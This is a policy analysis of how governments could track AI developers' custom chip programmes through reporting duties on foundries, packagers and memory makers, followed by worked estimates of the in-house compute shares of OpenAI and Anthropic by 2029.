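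To get an individual export licence for a particular transaction, an exporter has to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security what it wants to ship, how much and to whom, and sometimes has to show how powerful the chip is. For example, in January 2026 the bureau adopted a policy of case-by-case review for exports to China of chips below 21,000 TPP (total processing performance) and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Licence records don't cover chips that a developer installs domestically.

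The November rule requires a licence for foreign data centres that serve companies from restricted countries, but only above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. To show that it doesn't need a licence, a supplier must collect evidence of how the data centre checks its customers. These records could show which developer rents a building full of chips, but the supplier doesn't have to find out who designed them.

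### Surveys and the abandoned cluster reports

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the US Commerce Department survey companies about the industries that national defence depends on, and the companies must answer. A survey could cover all six facts. For example, the department could ask OpenAI how many chip engineers it employs, Broadcom what fees it charges and TSMC how many wafers it makes. The act generally protects confidential answers from publication, so outsiders would probably see only industry totals. Congress also has to renew most of the act's powers from time to time, so anyone counting on a survey would need to check first that section 705 is in force.

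A voluntary request is much weaker. During the 2021 chip shortage, the department asked semiconductor companies for the top three customers of each product and each customer's share of sales. TSMC responded but said it had given no customer-specific data, which would include a count of one developer's chips.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report the existence and location of large computing clusters and "the amount of total computing power available in each cluster", according to Sastry and colleagues. The initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and included clusters that companies planned to acquire within six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau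 finalized the rule.

The proposal would have given officials a good record of where large clusters were. But, like the training totals in AI laws, it wouldn't have shown which developers were replacing Nvidia. Requiring operators to report the make and model of their chips would have fixed this with little extra work, because they have to know which chips they own to calculate the chips' combined computing power.

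| Regime | Team size | Design budget | Tape-outs | Production volume | Suppliers | In-house share | Who sees the information, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No | No | No | No | Perhaps the chips used for training | At most for one training run | EU AI Office, on request |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | No | No | No | No | State offices and the public, but nothing about chips |
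| US foundry reports | No | No | No | Yes, for authorized designers | Foundry | No | Export bureau, within 30 days of the quarter's end |
| US approved-designer list | No | No | No | No | No | No | The public, once the bureau approves a designer |
| US monthly shipment reports | No | No | No | Only shipments to five countries | Companies in each transaction | For those shipments | Export bureau, the following month |
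| US export licences | No | No | No | Quantity in each application | Exporter | No | Export officials, before shipment |
| Defense Production Act survey | If asked | If asked | If asked | If asked | If asked | If asked | Commerce Department, when it runs a survey |
| 2023 order and 2024 proposal | No | No | No | No | No | No, only total computing power | Nobody, since neither is in force |

### What a rule for chip programmes would ask

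Published proposals cover parts of what a dedicated rule would need. Sastry and colleagues describe a registry in which each AI chip could receive a physical identifier at the factory, and the foundry, the packager and the end user could all help to track it. Such a registry would include chips that are never sold. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) concentrates on cloud companies, which would verify large customers, keep records and report customers that match a high-risk profile. It leaves open whether similar duties should apply to companies that use their own computing internally.

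These two schemes cover where finished chips are and who uses them. The questions below also cover the period before a chip exists. They are inferred from gaps in current rules, and no government has proposed them in this form.

| Subject | What the developer would report | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | Date, foundry, process and intended work | Foundry |
| Design partners | Which company did which stage | The partners |
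| Wafers | Number ordered and received each quarter | Foundry |
| Memory | Gigabytes ordered from each maker, even if a partner placed the order | Memory makers |
| Deployment | Number of chips by model, rated performance and location | Packager and data-centre operator |
| Planned in-house share | A range for the next 12 months | Nobody |

The list deliberately omits team size and budget because an official who knows the tape-outs and wafer orders has little need for them.

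The deployment question should cover both merchant and in-house chips, whether rented or owned, so that officials can calculate the in-house share.

The rule would need one threshold for chip designs and another for fleets of running chips. If it covered only developers already running many chips, the government wouldn't hear about a new programme until long after the design was finished. Jalapeño, for example, went to the foundry in late 2025, but most of its 2027 output is expected near the end of that year. The duty to report a tape-out, when a finished design goes to the foundry, could apply to every chip that foundries must already presume to be controlled, so foundries wouldn't have to learn a new definition.

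The duty to report deployed chips could start at, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4,350 of Google's TPUv7s at Epoch AI's conversion rate. As chips get faster, it would take fewer of them to reach a fixed threshold. Egan and Heim recommend that the government, in consultation with industry, regularly reassess the threshold in their scheme, and a chip-reporting threshold would need the same review.

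### Checking one company's numbers against another's

A developer's report is much more useful if it can be checked against other companies' records. The government should ask each company only for facts the company can observe itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that a contract may bar a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that even with the file it can be hard to judge how powerful the chip will be. But a foundry always knows which process it used and how many wafers it made.

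Matching the records would still take judgement. Suppose a developer reports 100,000 new chips with 216 gigabytes of memory each, the same amount as Jalapeño. Those chips hold 21.6 million gigabytes in total, but the memory makers report delivering 32.4 million gigabytes for the project, enough for 150,000 chips. The extra memory could be in a warehouse, or in 50,000 chips that the developer didn't report.

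The memory could also have been lost in packages that failed their tests. Epoch AI's range for the share of packages that pass, estimated for an Nvidia chip, runs from 65% to 95%. At 65%, making 100,000 working chips would use 33.2 million gigabytes, slightly more than the makers delivered, so the developer's report would be believable. At 95%, the delivered memory would have yielded 142,500 working chips, 42,500 more than the developer reported.

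The packager's count of passed and failed units would show how many finished chips worked, which the foundry's wafer count wouldn't, because each failed package also contained a processor. Packagers' records are therefore probably the best single check on an in-house programme, but the existing quarterly reports come from foundries, which may not do the packaging themselves.

A foundry could also under-report its output. Sastry and colleagues think this is unlikely, but suggest that inspectors could put instruments on the manufacturing equipment or look for undeclared purchases of chipmaking materials. Those methods would suit an international agreement between rivals better than a routine American filing.

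The detailed reports would have to be confidential, but the government could publish each developer's in-house share once a year in broad bands, such as under 10% or 10% to 25%. That would help outside assessors more than an industry total would, and it might reveal less if few companies file. If only OpenAI and Anthropic filed, each could subtract its own figure from a published total and learn the other's exactly.

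### How developers might avoid the rule

A developer could most easily avoid reporting by putting the work in its design partner's name. Broadcom could place the order with TSMC, employ most of the engineers and even own the finished design, and the developer could then say it had simply bought a Broadcom chip. A rule that applied only to the legal owner of a design would not cover the developer's programme.

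A better test would be who receives the chips. According to Holland & Knight, US export officials already treat a company as the primary remote user of a data centre if it uses more than half of the computing power. A reporting rule could similarly attribute a chip to any developer that receives more than half of its production. Jalapeño would then count as OpenAI's chip, whatever the terms of the contract with Broadcom. Google's TPUs wouldn't count as Anthropic's, because Epoch AI expected Anthropic to take only 10% to 20% of the 2026 production. The test would work less well in a chip's first months, when one early customer might receive nearly all of the production, so officials should also ask who chose the architecture.

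A developer could also move its chip team to a foreign subsidiary. The November rule is a model for handling this, since it makes foundries check separately where some designers are located and where their ultimate parents are based. But a developer could own 49% of a foreign chip company and argue that it isn't the parent. The production test would still work if most of the chips went to the developer.

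The rule would provide the most information about developers in the United States and allied countries, and very little about the Chinese developers that export controls are meant to restrain. A Chinese foundry making chips for a Chinese AI company has no reason to answer an American questionnaire, and the United States has few ways to compel it to. Extending the rule to China would require an international registry that China agreed to join.

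Some developers would report late. A company negotiating with Nvidia, for example, might prefer to keep quiet about a failed tape-out for several months. If the foundry had to report the same tape-out within 30 days, officials would know that the developer's report was missing. Fines might not deter a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, but export law offers a stronger precedent. Katten explains that if a foreign data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use and can't ship freely. Similarly, a developer that repeatedly failed to report could lose its approved or authorized status, and its foundry would then need a licence for each shipment. That could stop a chip programme, so it would be too severe a penalty for a first late report.

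Companies might also divide a chip to stay below the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security has warned that a customer could order a processor just under a transistor limit and have another firm package it into a more powerful product. The threshold should therefore apply to the finished package, which is another reason to include packagers.

### Objections to the rule

Developers would object that their chip plans are trade secrets. This is only partly convincing for most of the questions, because a tape-out date and a wafer count don't reveal how a circuit works, and foundries already give the US government product names and quantities for authorized designers. The objection is much stronger for the planned in-house share. If Nvidia learned that a customer expected its own chips to cover only 5% of its needs next year, the customer would lose most of its bargaining power. Also,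 no other company can confirm the plan, and a developer could change it a week after filing. If one question had to be dropped to get the rule accepted, it should be this one.

The security of the data is a more serious concern. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator holding such information would be a "uniquely attractive target" for commercial and foreign spies, and that staff who moved between the regulator and a competitor could take secrets with them. A rival government that obtained a file of every developer's wafer orders and sites would learn how fast American computing power was going to grow and where it was located.

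The government could make a leak less damaging, though not harmless, by collecting no design files, storing locations separately from production figures, deleting old plans and restricting where officials work after they leave. Sastry and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that would let developers prove facts about their computing without exposing everything. Similar methods might eventually let a foundry and a developer show that their chip counts match without revealing them to the regulator, but nobody has tested this on chip orders, and the check would have to allow for faulty chips.

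The burden on companies would probably be small. The bureau estimated that 20 additional approved designers would spend 385 hours on the paperwork, or about 19 hours each. A new quarterly report would take longer, because companies would have to collect figures from several suppliers. But even if each report took 100 hours at $200 an hour, the annual cost would be $80,000, compared with perhaps $500 million to design an ambitious chip. The two thresholds should also keep universities and small start-ups out of most of the reporting.

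The burden on the government could be harder to manage. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) reported in April that some observers saw the eight-month extension for chip designers as a tacit admission that the bureau had fallen behind. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include the major chip designers, told Congress that the bureau needed more staff and supported a proposed budget increase of $215 million. The bureau would need engineers who understand chip production to compare reports every quarter from developers, design partners, foundries, packagers and memory makers. Without them, it would do better to ask at first only about tape-outs and packaged chips, which come from a small number of foundries and packagers, and add the other questions later.

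## A worked estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic

Until officials collect records like these, an outsider has to estimate a developer's in-house share from announcements, press reports and arithmetic. OpenAI has a working chip and plans to produce it on a very large scale, while Anthropic has a small team and a rumoured production run. Both estimates are for the end of 2029, when OpenAI hopes to have its planned chips running.

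### OpenAI's announced capacity

In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced plans for 26 gigawatts of computing: 10 of its own chips, 10 of Nvidia's and 6 of AMD's. If everything arrived, the in-house share by power would be 10 ÷ 26, or about 38%. If only half of the in-house chips arrived and Nvidia and AMD delivered in full, the share would be 5 ÷ 21, or about 24%.

| Chips | Announced | Position in late 2026 |
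|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | 10 GW by the end of 2029 | Samples work; financing under discussion |
| Nvidia's | 10 GW | The $100 billion investment plan tied to it stalled |
| AMD's | 6 GW | No reported change |
| Google's | No figure | Reported intention to buy |

OpenAI's planned purchase of Google's TPUs is the least certain of the four. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* first reported it, citing one source. Bloomberg's report, carried in The Straits Times, also relies on one source, possibly the same one, and says the final terms are not yet known. Both companies declined to comment. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI pledges to buy Google AI chips* overstates this evidence, but the article adds that OpenAI has rented TPUs since 2025, which makes a purchase more believable.

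Jalapeño was not in commercial use in late October 2026, when Bloomberg described its deployment as planned for later in the year. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reports that Broadcom expected the first chips to be in use at Microsoft and other partners by the end of 2026, while OpenAI expected significant volume in 2027. OpenAI's in-house share in October was therefore about zero, and a few racks in December would hardly change it.

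The 38% share is a maximum only if the other suppliers deliver in full. If Nvidia delivered 5 gigawatts instead of 10, the share would rise to 48% even though OpenAI had no more chips of its own. The 26 gigawatts also exclude the chips OpenAI already uses. Epoch AI estimates these at 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or about 2 gigawatts at the 1.25 kilowatts per H100 of the Amazon cluster described earlier.

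The next table shows the share recalculated with these changes. Apart from the older chips, the inputs are judgements, and the Google figures are guesses because no quantities are public.

| Gigawatts running at the end of 2029 | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own chips | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| New Nvidia chips | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| AMD chips | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Google chips | 4 | 2 | 0 |
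| Older chips, treated as Nvidia's | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 21 | 19 |
| In-house share | 8% | 19% | 42% |

### What gigawatts leave out

Gigawatts measure the electricity that chips use, and chips differ in how much computing they do with it. An assessor can correct for this with one extra number, e, the computing per watt of the in-house chips relative to the average of the others:

In-house share of computing power = (own GW × e) ÷ (own GW × e + other GW)

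In the middle case, the share is 15% if e is 0.75 and 26% if e is 1.5. OpenAI's own chips will probably have an advantage here because most of them would date from 2028 and 2029, while some of the Nvidia chips would be several years older and less efficient.

Companies also count gigawatts differently. One figure may cover only the chips, another the servers as well, and a third the whole building with its cooling. Power figures don't separate training from inference either. If OpenAI still split its computing evenly between the two in 2029 and used its own chips only for inference, they would supply 38% of its inference in the middle case. OpenAI told Axios that it was considering chips for training too.

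### The reported Samsung run for Anthropic

In October 2026, several technology sites reported that Samsung would use its 2-nanometre process to make about 200,000 accelerators for Anthropic. At 1,300 watts each, the chips alone would draw 260 megawatts.

Anthropic's prospectus gives no comparable figure in gigawatts. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and another 5 of Google's TPUs, as of June. The TPU figure has since grown. The Russian technology site iXBT gives 5 gigawatts for 2027 and 10 for 2028. The Daily Upside attributes a share of Broadcom's planned sales to Anthropic that comes to about 16 gigawatts through the start of 2028. Anthropic's contracted or planned capacity is therefore somewhere between 10 and 21 gigawatts, not counting the Nvidia chips it rents.

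The Samsung chips' 0.26 gigawatts is between 1.2% and 2.5% of those totals. But capacity contracts often include power for servers and cooling. If these add 50% to the chips' power, the Samsung chips would account for 0.39 gigawatts, or between 1.8% and 3.8%.

The result is similar in H100-equivalents. The chip's reported speed is 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about twice an H100's, so the whole run would equal about 400,000 H100s. The 600,000 TPUs that Epoch AI expects Anthropic to take in 2026 alone would equal nearly 1.4 million H100s if they were all TPUv7s.

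### Where the report came from

In a funding announcement in May 2026, Anthropic said that the three big memory makers, which were investing in it, would help supply logic chips as well as memory. Samsung is the only one of the three with a foundry business, so the Korean press inferred that it had a manufacturing deal with Anthropic. Saleem was sceptical in *Anthropic’s Offhand Mention Of ‘Logic Chips’ Has The Korean Media Salivating*, and noted that MediaTek had just denied a nearly identical rumour.

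Better evidence came in July, when Liu's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* cited three people with direct knowledge of the project. The Korea Herald's *Samsung in talks to produce Anthropic’s advanced AI chips*, which relays that report, says Anthropic was talking to several chip design firms and had not yet reached detailed design.

Two weeks later, the talks had reportedly become an order. *三星晶圆代工拿下Anthropic自研AI芯片制造订单，采用2nm工艺* (钟, 2026) traces that claim to the Korean outlet NewsWorks, which cited unnamed industry insiders. *Samsung ma kolejnego dużego klienta. Rośnie konkurencja dla TSMC* (Telepolis) notes that neither company had confirmed it. In August, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) still described Samsung only as the reported manufacturer.

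The figure of 200,000 chips can't be traced in the same way. The Turkish site DonanımHaber had published it by 7 October without naming a source. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node*, a reprint from TechPowerUp dated 12 October, attributes it only to "the latest report". Both articles give the same numbers and name Broadcom as the design partner, so they probably share a source and don't confirm each other.

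The specification is a little odd too. At 4,000 trillion operations a second and 1,300 watts, the chip would do only about 9% more arithmetic per watt than a 700-watt H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022. It would also be slower than the TPUv7. An inference chip can manage with slower arithmetic if its memory is fast, but the reported memory is HBM3E, an older generation than the HBM4 in Samsung's recent deals. The figures could be early targets for a conservative first design, or a guess.

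Broadcom's role is at least plausible. The Next Web's *Samsung signs a $200 billion chip deal with Broadcom* describes a July memorandum that covers memory, 2-nanometre manufacturing and packaging until 2030. But anyone inventing a rumour could also have read about that memorandum. The Korean reporter 조's 1 October article, *퀄컴 놓쳤는데 테일러는 찼다…삼성 2나노, AI칩이 채운다*, lists the main customers for Samsung's new 2-nanometre plant in Texas without mentioning Anthropic. The omission is only slight evidence against the report, because Samsung also runs the process in Korea.

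An assessor can treat the talks as well established, the order as unconfirmed and the quantity as a rumour. A reasonable estimate is an even chance that Samsung makes a chip for Anthropic by the end of 2029, and about a one in five chance that it makes at least 200,000 by then.

### How team, budget and history move the estimates

**OpenAI.** With the older chips included, the announced plans imply an in-house share of 10 ÷ 28, or 36%. The history of other programmes is the strongest reason to lower this estimate. Microsoft is probably at 5% or less after seven years, and Amazon was still under half after about ten, while OpenAI's programme will be only five and a half years old at the end of 2029. Cutting the in-house chips to 3 gigawatts for this reason, and using the middle case for the rest, gives 15%.

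The budget evidence raises the estimate a little. Broadcom's talks about $30 billion to $50 billion of financing suggest that the production plans are serious. At the $35 billion per gigawatt of Anthropic's earlier TPU order, that money would buy 0.9 to 1.4 gigawatts, though press reports mention several gigawatts. Even 1.4 gigawatts is only about a seventh of the 10-gigawatt plan, so the middle case assumes 4 gigawatts rather than 8.

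The team's record mostly affects the low case. Because OpenAI already has a working chip, it is less likely than a beginner to end up with almost no in-house capacity. Without that record, 1 gigawatt would be a more reasonable low case than 2, and the lowest share would be 4% instead of 8%.

**Anthropic.** The reported run gives a starting point of 2% to 4%. The team size of 15, which is unconfirmed, doesn't rule out that run, because Broadcom could do most of the design. TrendForce notes that Anthropic has hired Clive Chan, who helped build OpenAI's chip programme, and one experienced recruit makes a big difference in a team that small. At OpenAI's pace, though, the first samples would arrive in mid-2028, leaving about 18 months for mass production.

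Anthropic can afford a run of 200,000 chips, which would cost $3 billion at the illustrative $15,000 per chip. If each chip had three quarters of a merchant chip's performance, the run would be more than twice the break-even volume. But Anthropic's minimum payments for TPUs and Amazon's chips reduce its incentive to hurry, and it might use its first chip mainly for internal tests, as Microsoft did. With a one-in-five chance of the full run and some chance of a smaller one, the expected share is below 1%.

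For OpenAI, the most useful new fact would be a binding production order for its own chips that covers 2028. Raising the in-house chips from 2 to 8 gigawatts, with everything else at the middle case, raises the in-house share from 11% to 32%. Raising the new Nvidia chips from 5 to 10 gigawatts lowers it only from 22% to 17%, and raising Google's chips from zero to 4 gigawatts lowers it from 21% to 17%. People have therefore given the reported TPU purchase too much attention as evidence about OpenAI's independence.

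A signed order with a quantity would also be the most useful evidence about Anthropic. An order for a million of the rumoured chips would bring Anthropic's in-house share to about 8% of the larger capacity total.

### Reliance on each supplier

The table gives the share of each developer's computing that would depend on each supplier at the end of 2029. Shares are measured by power unless noted. OpenAI's ranges cover every combination of the low and high values for each kind of chip.

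| Supplier layer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| In-house share | 8–42% | 0–4% |
| Sellers of finished chips | 58–92% | 96–100% |
| Nvidia alone | 28–67% | 5–32% |
| Broadcom as design partner | 10–52% | 45–75% |
| TSMC as foundry | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| HBM makers | About 100% | About 100% |
| Advanced packaging | About 100% | About 100% |
| Chip-design software and server builders | About 100% | About 100% |
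| Data-centre owners | Probably most | Probably most |

The range for Anthropic's Nvidia share is wide because the share is much larger when measured by contract value than by power. By contract value, it is about 32%. But at the SpaceXAI deal's original price per megawatt, the later $3.1 billion a month would rent only about 0.75 gigawatts, a small part of a 20-gigawatt fleet.

The Broadcom row counts TPUs as well as in-house chips, so it slightly overstates OpenAI's dependence on Broadcom if MediaTek designs some of the TPUs OpenAI buys. Broadcom is also Anthropic's lessor and lender. Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that Anthropic warned investors of "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect its access to computing. Anthropic would depend on Broadcom even more if it chose Broadcom for its own chip.

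TSMC's range stops short of a flat 100% partly because, according to 钟, Google is considering Samsung for some TPU production. A Samsung-made chip would give Anthropic a second foundry but not a wholly new supplier, because Anthropic already relies on Samsung's memory through its TPUs. 조, in *앤스로픽 메모리 '직거래'…삼성·하이닉스 가격 협상력 ↑*, cites a forecast by Samsung's securities affiliate that Samsung will supply 59% of Google's HBM this year. DonanımHaber adds that Samsung might package the new chip as well. Problems at Samsung could then delay the processor, memory and assembly of the same accelerator.

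### Would the method have worked in February 2025?

In February 2025, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a 40-person team designing a chip with Broadcom, which TSMC would manufacture, and that it was aiming for mass production in 2026. An assessor at the time could have started from that plan and compared it with earlier projects. Google had taken about two years to deploy its first accelerator, and Microsoft had taken about four to announce one.

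| Question | Likely forecast in February 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI need a design partner? | Yes, with so few engineers | Yes, Broadcom |
| When will it have a chip to show? | Late 2026 to late 2028, counting from October 2024 | June 2026 |
| Will the first chip be competitive? | Probably not | Yes for inference, on OpenAI's own numbers |
| When will it make large numbers? | 2027 or later | Expected in 2027 |
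| In-house share in October 2026? | Zero to 2% | About zero |
| How large will the plan become? | Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips | 10 gigawatts, announced eight months later |

The forecasts about suppliers and the in-house share were right, though almost any method would have got the share right, because a company that has only just started making chips can't have many of them. The assessor would have been too pessimistic about the date and quality of the first chip, mainly because the headcount didn't account for Broadcom's staff or the team's experience with TPUs. Reuters' sources were too optimistic, and their date for mass production was probably about a year too early.

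The assessor's worst error was underestimating the size of the plan. Ten gigawatts would take several million chips, a scale that neither a team of 40 nor a $500 million design budget indicated. Most of the plan is still unbuilt, so the lower guess may prove more accurate than it now looks.

This is a single case, and a lenient test, because whoever made these forecasts already knew the result. But it suggests how the Anthropic estimate could be wrong. A team of 15 with a good partner might produce a decent chip sooner than the history implies, and Anthropic could then announce a plan for many times more than 200,000 chips. Its in-house share at the end of 2029 would still depend on how many of those chips Samsung or TSMC had delivered by then. At OpenAI's pace, they would have had about a year and a half to deliver them.
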